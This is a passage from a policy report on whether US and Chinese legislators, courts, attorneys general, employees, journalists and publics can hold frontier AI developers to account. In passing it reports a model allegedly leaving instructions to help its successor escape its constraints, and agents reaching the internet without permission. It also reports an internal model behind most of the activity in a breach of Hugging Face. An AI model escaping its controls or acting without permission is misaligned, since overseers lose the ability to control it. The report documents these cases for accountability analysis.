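- Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.
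- Maggie Hassan, expected to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, as National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* notes.
- Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to lead the House Science Committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, but warned that politics might make it harder to legislate on than fusion or quantum technology.

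House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That is faster than California or New York requires, but so far it is only a request.

The committees will have priorities other than AI. Robert Garcia, the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee, has said his first priority is corruption in the Trump administration. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* suggests that if the administration withholds documents, investigators may turn to companies, which have more to lose by refusing. AI companies with close ties to the White House could therefore face questions that have little to do with safety.

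### Money from the AI industry

Two networks of political committees spent most of the AI industry's campaign money in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the information on funders comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

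| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised by its committee, Public First Action |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
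| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the primary defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, but the side that spent more lost that race. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. In Florida it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

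With help from Public First, voters have elected two people to Congress who worked on state AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's original AI Act. Both have seen the industry fight such a law.

Both networks depend largely on money from the technology industry, so a politician who wants stricter rules may still owe something to a developer. Mesa gives an example in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, built an AI program with help from Anthropic's Claude. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September, the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating the researcher's concerns, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office says he did not know about the program and never used its material.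 The episode illustrates how donations could enter into a political calculation, but it is not evidence that they influenced Jeffries.

More than 50 advocacy groups have asked Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, to choose committee leaders who refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot give any directly to candidates.) Neither leader had commented at the time.

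Companies also lobby lawmakers directly. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, CBS News reported. Anthropic has offered Congress a bill of its own. Lawmakers need the companies' technical knowledge, and both proposals would place real duties on developers. But a company that helps draft a rule can steer it towards things it already does. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, said at a Newsweek webinar that some AI leaders ask for regulation while hoping it won't do too much.

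### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

A member of Congress can send a company written questions, but the company can decline to answer. A subpoena, by contrast, is a legal order to produce documents or testify. If a company defies one, Congress can ask a court to enforce it, or it can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its safety incidents. Among other things, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but as the minority party they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to make that happen.

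Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more authority because he chaired a subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* adds that he objected that outside reviewers could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. His letter identified specific missing evidence, which a general hearing on AI might not have done.

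OpenAI responded to news of the investigation by pointing to the detailed report it had already published, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so his successor will decide whether to pursue any questions OpenAI has left unanswered.

Congress can move quickly when a scandal is easy to understand. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. By 3 December Huang had answered questions in private and at a public Senate hearing. But few members of Congress have the technical knowledge needed to explain why a company let a hacking test continue after an alert.

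A select committee on AI could bring that knowledge together. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October. Since then, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, some of the future chairs have lobbied against a panel that could take subjects away from their committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over him on 1 December, and Schumer has not given his view. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not decided whether to create a Senate committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The existing chairs have a selfish reason to object, but they can also reasonably argue that a new panel would need months to hire staff and might have no power to write laws.

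City governments have begun to ask questions too. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from people at AI companies and people who had recently left them. A city has little power over how a company trains its models, but its hearings can put insiders' warnings on the public record.

### What lawsuits reveal

In an American civil case, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, gives a private citizen some of the investigative power that Congress has.

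*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books used to train AI, shows how courts can hold developers to account. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their original complaint centred on Books3, a well-known collection of pirated books. Discovery then produced evidence that Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million more copies from two pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described these downloads and held that training on books could be lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed later that year to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

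The authors' lawsuit revealed facts about training data that Anthropic had not volunteered, and made the company change what data it kept. But the public learned of the downloads about four years after they began, and the settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw any model. A settlement also ends discovery, so a company with enough money can pay to keep further documents from coming out. Judges often let the parties keep sensitive documents confidential, too.

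Lawsuits can also reveal how a company's leaders behave. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that, before the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman's conduct. Such evidence can help outsiders judge whether a board can control its chief executive.

Some companies change a product before any court has ruled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. The lawsuit was probably one reason for the change, though not the only one. Suing over a feared future catastrophe is harder, because American plaintiffs normally have to show an injury that has already happened or is imminent.

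State attorneys general can investigate and sue on the public's behalf, so they depend less on an injured person coming forward. Voters elect most of them directly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned by investigating of losses of control that OpenAI had not made public.

Republican states are also investigating OpenAI. Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a 15-state inquiry into the company that includes Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and four other states in November, so a new official will decide whether Iowa keeps leading the inquiry.

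### Employees who speak up

Employees can see problems during training and internal use, when almost no outsider can. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to silence them. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

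The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

If a product engineer at OpenAI had noticed in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and had reported it, SB 53 would probably not have protected the engineer, because the job did not involve safety incidents. To be protected, a colleague on a safety team would still have had to connect the activity to a possible catastrophe or a breach of the Act. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but it may not help if the dangerous conduct was legal.

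Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend whistleblower protection to AI employees and contractors across the country. It would cover reports of security weaknesses and dangers as well as lawbreaking, and let people who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

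Some employees publicly criticize their companies when they resign. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to him when they questioned OpenAI that week, according to AP. But a resignation removes a critic from the company, and that person can no longer see what it does next.

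Staff who stay can have more direct influence. OpenAI employees protested after Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, which led Brockman to drop a planned $25 million donation to the group. He had already given it the same amount earlier in the year. The protest did not change how OpenAI builds its models. Employees' influence depends on how badly the company needs them, and it may decline as AI systems do more of the research.

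### Reporters and freedom-of-information requests

Journalists can ask employees for information without a subpoena and publish it within days. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon said it would not enforce those terms and released most former employees from them. Without that report, some former employees who were well placed to warn the public might have stayed silent.

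Reporting can also lead officials to release records. On 7 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Twelve days later Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records covering nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had been shipped by May. The release let Americans see how much computing power their government had been willing to let Chinese developers buy.

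Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act applies to government agencies, not companies or Congress. Two of its exemptions matter most for frontier models. One covers properly classified information, which would include the cyber evaluations under the June 2026 order. The other covers trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the second exemption easier to use, ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that the government does not have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

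An agency could therefore withhold most of what a developer gives CAISI in confidence. A request might still produce emails, meeting records or the terms of a testing agreement, and anyone whose request is refused can sue. The exemptions protect legitimate secrets, such as instructions for breaking into a network, but they also make it hard for the public to find out whether officials ignored a warning.

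### How soon these channels act

The Hugging Face breach gives a rough measure of their speed. It began on 11 July 2026, about six weeks after agents first reached the internet without permission.

| Date | Action | Days after the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Deadline for OpenAI to answer House Democrats | 44 |
| 9 September 2026 | Hawley opens his investigation | 60 |
| 30 September 2026 | Bonta serves a subpoena | 81 |
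| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | 115 |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 128 |
| 3 January 2027 | Democratic chairs gain subpoena power | 176 |

Only employees could have acted during the six weeks before the breach, though reporters could have too if an employee had told them. In principle, a congressional committee can investigate a model still in training, and a court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but both need to know about the activity. Voters and legislators can act earlier still, through ballot measures and laws that set the conditions under which companies build models, but they cannot use these to respond to a particular test that is going wrong.

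### Do these channels amount to real oversight?

People who think these groups can hold developers to account can point to how the channels support one another. The outside researchers' report gave Hawley evidence for his questions, and a state investigation produced a count of incidents that OpenAI had not published. Companies also know that their emails may appear in court, which gives them a reason to be careful in advance. Political spending has not protected the industry from public opinion either. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit.

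California's attorney general comes closest to passing the five-part test. He can demand answers, check them against company documents and ask a court to impose consequences, and he is accountable to voters. His complaint also made part of the evidence public. This counts as accountability even though OpenAI disputes the allegations and no court has ruled on them.

But it came too late to prevent the breach, and it depended on Hugging Face disclosing the attack. A developer may release several new models in the time a lawsuit takes to reach trial. Congress has been even slower. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and Congress has done little about it since.

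The industry's influence is greatest over new legislation, which could give outsiders a role before AI models are released. If every Democrat in the new Senate supported a safety bill, they would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A group like Leading the Future could therefore stop a bill by persuading only a few senators or the President, without having to win most elections.

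## Can Chinese citizens, legislators, courts and journalists hold developers or the state to account?

Chinese citizens, courts and journalists have made technology companies pay compensation and change their products. They have much less power over the authorities that regulate those companies. Anyone can send officials comments, complaints and requests for information, and officials sometimes act on them, but the public cannot dismiss an official who ignores them. None of these channels appears to have influenced how a Chinese company trains a frontier model.

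### When the public gets to comment

Chinese regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before they finish it. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, describes how the CAC wrote its first two sets of rules on algorithms:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus writes a draft with help from universities, think tanks and companies.
2. The CAC's other bureaus comment on it.
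3. Other ministries comment.
4. The CAC publishes the draft, and anyone can comment.
5. The ministries comment on a revised version, and the CAC issues the final rules, sometimes jointly with them.

More than a hundred experts may advise on a single regulation, and some write parts of it. Sheehan found that Xi and other top leaders set priorities but were not the main authors of these rules, which left room for mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies to influence them. Technology companies, for example, persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis".

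Ordinary citizens see the text only after the experts and two rounds of officials have worked on it. They can still change it, but by then the regulators have chosen which problem to address and the basic approach.

### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

The CAC published its draft Measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other regulators on 13 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). The table compares the final text with the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English in *Translation*.

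| Subject | April draft | July text | Who mainly benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only | Developers and research institutes |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective steps to make them more accurate and reliable | Developers |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities | Developers |
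| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining | Developers |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type | No specific ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information | Developers |
| Identity | Users must give their real identity | No such requirement in the Measures, though other laws may impose one | Both |
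| Complaints | Providers must have a way to handle them | Providers must also publish the procedure and response times | Users |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine | Developers |

Most of the changes suited developers better than users. A common objection to the draft was that no company could guarantee the truth of everything a language model wrote, and the July text dropped that demand. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, point out that public statements by industry figures and legal experts suggested what they had submitted. Users gained a clearer complaints procedure but lost the ban on profiling.

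The public comments may not have caused these changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries, all of which promote AI, were among the signatories of the final version and could have demanded looser rules themselves. In the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, Sheehan traces a new clause on unfair competition to the market regulator, which also signed only the final version. The CAC did not publish the comments it received or explain which it had accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether it listened to a company, a professor or another ministry.

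The final July text also changed who would receive information. Under the draft, regulators could require providers to supply details of their data and algorithms that might affect "users trust or choices". The July text requires providers to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential. The draft did not clearly promise the public this information, but its wording suggested that users might need it.

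### Who took part in the export-control consultation

Companies also had an early say in the export controls that China proposed in October 2026. In answers republished by IT之家, the commerce ministry said that before releasing the draft it had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the plan and had listened to major companies. The public could then comment by email, fax or post from 16 October to 15 November. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, welcomed opinions from all of society, "especially the industrial and commercial circles".

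The duty to register exports took effect before the consultation closed, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. A state broadcaster's social media account, cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. More than three weeks before the consultation closed, leading developers were therefore already using the new system and could tell officials how it worked in practice.

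Neither ministry appears to have published the comments or a list of commenters, so it is unclear whether anyone outside industry and research took part.

### What the legislature can compel

The National People's Congress has strong powers over ministries on paper. During the annual session, a delegation or any 30 deputies can put formal questions to the State Council or one of its ministries, which must answer. The Congress can also create a committee of inquiry, and the constitution obliges the relevant organisations and citizens to give it the information it needs. Such a committee could in principle ask DeepSeek about its safety tests, but the Congress does not seem to have ever set one up.

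Individual deputies mostly make suggestions, which the relevant agency normally has three months to answer, or six if the matter is complicated. The agency can reply by explaining why it disagrees. A deputy cannot order a company to hand over documents, as the chair of an American congressional committee often can. Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time, can also submit proposals but cannot pass laws.

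Members of both bodies now often raise AI. In March 2025 Lei Jun, a deputy and the founder of Xiaomi, called for stricter rules on AI systems that copy people's faces and voices. The actor Jin Dong, a member of the advisory body, made a similar appeal after fraudsters used his likeness to deceive fans. The CAC issued its rules on labelling AI content the same month. The two men's appeals may have added support for the rules but did not prompt them, because the CAC had published a draft the previous September.

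Lei's case also raises a conflict of interest, because Xiaomi develops AI models. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the AI company iFlytek, is also a deputy and has used the annual session to ask for a national plan for advanced AI. Executives like them know the technology better than most legislators but are unlikely to press for an investigation of their own companies.

### Laws drafted by scholars

Chinese legal scholars have proposed stronger checks on developers than any deputy has won. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a model AI law. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the model law would require a government permit before anyone developed or released an AI system on a "negative list". That could give officials a say during training, which the filing procedure does not. Developers of foundation models, the large models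 on which others build products, would also need an independent body, made up mostly of outside members, to report each year on their social responsibility.

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) compares the Academy's proposal with drafts from the China University of Political Science and Law and from Nanjing University. They disagree about who should pay when AI causes harm:

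- The Academy's draft would make a company that provides an AI service prove that it was not at fault. Victims would benefit, because the company has most of the evidence.
- The China University of Political Science and Law would hold the maker of a foundation model fully liable, alongside the companies using it, if it knew or should have known about misuse. Open-source models would have exemptions.
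- Nanjing University would divide liability among developers, providers and users according to their fault, their control over the system and their contribution to the harm.

The Academy's draft would also protect employees who report safety or legal concerns. A company that retaliated would face a penalty of at least 12 months' wages.

China's privacy law is a mixed precedent for these drafts. A government office asked scholars to work on a privacy law in the early 2000s. They produced a text in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years and little of their text survived. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led a new draft in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process, and a somewhat similar law passed in 2021. Both experiences suggest that scholars cannot make the leadership pursue a law, but can shape its content once the leadership wants one.

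No AI law had reached that stage by December 2026. In *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a July interview in China Daily, two other scholars defended making rules for particular sectors first and a general law later. The interview also recommended eventually moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level legislation. This might help accountability a little, because a bill before the Standing Committee gets a wider debate than a rule the CAC writes itself.

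### Suing a company

Individuals have won some cases against companies that use AI. Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou have special courts for internet disputes. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The judges found that the company had neglected several duties under the Measures on generative AI, such as giving people a way to complain. A private plaintiff had therefore in effect helped to enforce the regulator's rules.

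That judgment did not apply to the model's developer. The defendant was using another company's model, so the court refused to order the defendant to remove Ultraman from the training data. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies used her recordings without her consent to create an artificial voice.

Workers dismissed because of AI have also won cases. A Hangzhou company employed a man to supervise the quality of a large language model, then offered him a lower-paid job because AI could do much of his work, and dismissed him when he refused. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case in Beijing, an arbitration commission held that a company's adoption of AI was its own business decision and did not count as an unforeseeable change of circumstances. ChinaFile reports that lawyers now expect employers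 to consider retraining or reassigning workers before dismissing them.

In all these cases the plaintiff could see the harm and prove it. Someone worried about a model still in training would find that much harder. China has no equivalent of broad American discovery, so plaintiffs must gather most of the evidence themselves, although a judge can order the other side to produce a particular document. A Chinese lawsuit is therefore less likely to uncover something like Anthropic's downloads of pirated books.

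Citizens can also sue a government agency over a decision that affects their own rights. They cannot ask the court to review the Measures on generative AI, because the law on administrative lawsuits excludes ministry-level rules from such review. A developer whose filing the CAC had refused might have a case, but it would need the CAC's goodwill for its next product.

### Prosecutors and complaint lines

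Chinese prosecutors can sue on the public's behalf when a company harms many people. In 2020 prosecutors in Hangzhou sued a short-video company that had collected children's personal information without proper parental consent. Its algorithm had also recommended videos containing the children's details to other users. The company settled in 2021, agreeing to change its practices, apologise and pay 150,000 yuan. Prosecutors in Beijing meanwhile pressed the city's internet regulator to supervise the company properly, and the regulator did so.

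The Beijing action is one of the few examples of an outside body holding an internet regulator to account. But prosecutors work under party leadership and choose their own cases, and a citizen can only send them a tip. The privacy law also lets consumer organisations bring such suits, as well as other organisations selected by the CAC. A digital-rights group would therefore need the CAC's approval to sue over training data, even though the case might expose the CAC's own failures.

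People can complain more easily than they can sue. City governments run the 12345 hotline for public services, the market regulator takes consumer complaints on 12315, and the CAC takes reports of illegal online content on 12377. Beijing ranks its districts by how quickly and how well they resolve 12345 calls, so local officials have a strong reason to deal with them. Under the Measures, users can also report an AI service to the authorities. A report may lead the CAC to inspect the company, but it gives the user no right to see the company's filing or the result of the inspection.

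### Asking the government for information

Under China's Open Government Information Regulations, in force since 2008, anyone can ask an agency for a document. Since 2019, applicants have not had to show a special need for it. The agency has 20 working days to reply and can extend the deadline by another 20.

Suppose someone asked for the safety tests that a chatbot company had filed with the state. Several exemptions could apply:

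- **Security and stability:** an agency must withhold state secrets and anything that might endanger national security, public security, economic security or social stability.
- **Trade secrets:** an agency must withhold information whose release would harm the company, unless the company agrees or secrecy would seriously damage the public interest.
- **Internal and enforcement records:** an agency may withhold discussion records, drafts and the files of its enforcement cases.

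American law also exempts classified information and trade secrets, but it has no general exemption for social stability. Such an exemption could cover almost any embarrassing fact about a popular product. The Regulations apply to administrative bodies, but the CAC is also the office of a party commission, so an official could argue that a document belongs to the party and so falls outside them.

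An applicant who is refused information must apply for an official review before going to court. If a central ministry refused the request, the ministry itself conducts the review. Someone who asked how many AI services had failed the filing procedure could therefore wait months before a judge saw the case.

### What journalists and researchers may publish

Reporting has led to the clearest public victory over Chinese algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, described how the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me used algorithms to set routes, deadlines and pay. Riders ran red lights to meet the deadlines, and some died. The article relied partly on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a huge public outcry.

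The companies first offered small changes. Ele.me let customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexibility. State media joined the criticism and called for more oversight. According to Sheehan, the outcry led within a year to new provisions on algorithms that schedule workers. The final rules, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that assign their orders.

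Regulators responded even faster to an earlier controversy. The face-swapping app Zao became China's most downloaded iPhone app within days of its launch in August 2019, and the press and public criticised it as a risk to privacy. By November the CAC had issued rules that included a requirement to label fake video and audio, though Sheehan considers the rules hasty and vague.

Journalists have had less freedom to expose officials than to expose companies. *Renwu* also interviewed a doctor who had tried to warn people about the coronavirus at the start of the pandemic. Censors removed the interview, which was about official failure, but the magazine's attack on two delivery companies stayed online and changed the law. Two articles cannot establish a general rule, but the difference fits the press's legal position. Online news services need a licence from the CAC, and the government bars private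 investors from the news-gathering business. A reporter investigating how the CAC had approved a dangerous model would work for a publication whose licence the CAC could withdraw.

Independent researchers have more freedom when their subject is technical, as Concordia AI's published assessments of frontier models show. But rules issued in 2021 generally forbid anyone who finds a security flaw from publishing it before a fix is available, or from giving the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. That year the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the foreign group that maintained Log4j. Delaying publication helps keep flaws from attackers, but the rules also give the state the information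 well before the public.

### How often officials respond to citizens

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) used a field experiment to test whether Chinese officials answer ordinary people. They posed as citizens who needed help getting state income support and sent online requests to 2,103 county governments, randomly assigning each county one of four messages. About a third of the counties that received a plain request replied. Threatening to organise a group protest or to complain to higher officials raised the reply rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal party member had no clear effect.

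In *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) tested the "mayor's mailboxes" through which people can write to their city government by sending more than 1,200 realistic appeals. Roughly four in ten received a reply, a rate the researchers considered comparable to that of similar services in democracies. Cities with more modern economies and more social conflict responded better.

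These results give reason to doubt that Chinese officials simply ignore the public, but they do not carry over well to frontier AI. The requests concerned routine local services, and a local official could answer them without offending a powerful company or questioning national policy. The experiments also measured replies, and an official can reply without solving the problem.

The threats probably worked for reasons that apply less to AI policy. County officials have several levels of government above them and may lose a promotion if a complaint reaches one. The CAC's leaders have very few superiors a citizen could complain to. Delivery riders could also recognise one another in the street and share a grievance, while people who fear a model might escape its developer are scattered and may not know the model exists.

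### Is responsiveness a form of accountability?

The Chinese government argues that its system is democratic. Xi began to speak of "whole-process people's democracy" in 2019, and the State Council Information Office set out the idea in a white paper, *China: Democracy That Works* (2021). The white paper argues that people need a voice in consultation, decisions, management and supervision as well as in elections, and that a democracy should solve the problems they care about. On this view, China, where officials rewrote the rules for delivery algorithms soon after a magazine article, has a stronger claim to be democratic than the United States, where voters choose a president every four years but cannot get a safety law through Congress.

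This argument has some merit. China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI while Congress was still debating what to do, and public anger led to improvements in at least one of those rules. Officials who want to avoid unrest have an incentive to find out what people dislike.

But officials choose when to listen to the public. They decided, for example, whether to publish a draft on generative AI, which comments to accept and whether to explain their choices. In Bovens's terms, sending comments was participation rather than accountability. The county officials in Chen, Pan and Xu's experiment did face a form of accountability, because a superior could question and punish them. The citizen could not punish anyone directly, so the threat worked by alerting that superior.

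This arrangement can protect the public when party leaders share the public's complaint, as they did about the delivery companies. But if many Chinese people wanted AI development to slow down and the leadership wanted it to speed up, officials could listen and still refuse, and the public could not vote them out.

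## What do the two publics think of how AI is governed?

In surveys, Chinese people express far more trust in AI than Americans do, and they are more than twice as likely to consider current safeguards adequate. Majorities in both countries say AI needs regulation. But the main surveys of 2025 and 2026 have no Chinese data on how far people trust their own government to regulate AI, so the two publics cannot be directly compared on that question.

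### The same questions in both countries

The most detailed comparison is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each country. It measured trust with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it.

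*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, asked the simpler question of how much people trust AI. Edelman surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025 and counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) republishes many of the results.

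| Question | China | United States | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much do you trust" AI? | 87% trust | 32% trust | Edelman |
| Willingness to trust AI systems, average score out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.8 | Melbourne and KPMG |
| Are current rules and safeguards adequate? (four statements combined) | 69% agree | 29% agree | Melbourne and KPMG |
| "Regulation of AI is needed" | 63% agree | 72% agree | Melbourne and KPMG |
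| Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | No figure in Stanford's chart | 31% | Ipsos |
| Do you trust government regulators to tell the truth about generative AI? | Not asked | 25% | Edelman |

The difference on regulation is smaller than the others and harder to interpret, because people who are happy with the present rules and people who want much stricter ones could both agree that regulation is needed. KPMG (2025) describes the American result as 72 per cent "saying more regulation is needed", but the question was only whether regulation is needed.

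The Melbourne researchers asked only about confidence in the government's ability to "develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". At least half of Americans lacked that confidence, while China was among the countries where most people had it. These answers don't show whether people trust their government to regulate AI companies, since a person might trust a ministry to use AI well in hospitals but doubt that it could supervise a company like Alibaba.

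Edelman does not explain why it left the questions about officials out of its Chinese poll. It does ask Chinese people about their government in its annual survey of trust in institutions. China requires official approval for social surveys run for foreign organisations, which may have influenced the choice of questions.

### Opinion on frontier AI and severe risks

None of these questions is about frontier models. The Melbourne researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring. Their results therefore combine views on cancer diagnosis and chatbots, and are weak evidence of whether people want a regulator to inspect a model before release.

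American polls deal more directly with how AI is governed. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Later that year, a Future of Life Institute poll on superhuman AI found that 64 per cent thought it should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its wording deserves more scrutiny than Gallup's, but both polls found majority support for safety limits on AI.

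Americans are less sure that their government would regulate AI well. In a spring 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Ipsos found 31 per cent trust at about the same time, but it asked about "responsible" rather than "effective" regulation and recruits people differently, so the 13-point gap may not reflect a change of opinion.

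The Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey of all 50 states, asked in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41 per cent said not far enough, 27 per cent said too far, and about a third were unsure. "Not far enough" led in every state. Stanford HAI reports that party made little difference to the answers, which is unusual for a question about federal regulation.

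Surveys on severe risks are much rarer in China. In April 2024 Nick Corvino and a colleague at Peking University surveyed about 1,000 students there and at Tsinghua University. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 78 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. They ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters as a possible cause of human extinction. Students at China's two most prestigious universities are not representative of the country, but many of its future AI researchers and officials will come from that group.

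All these surveys also predate the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, so they cannot show how either public reacted to it.

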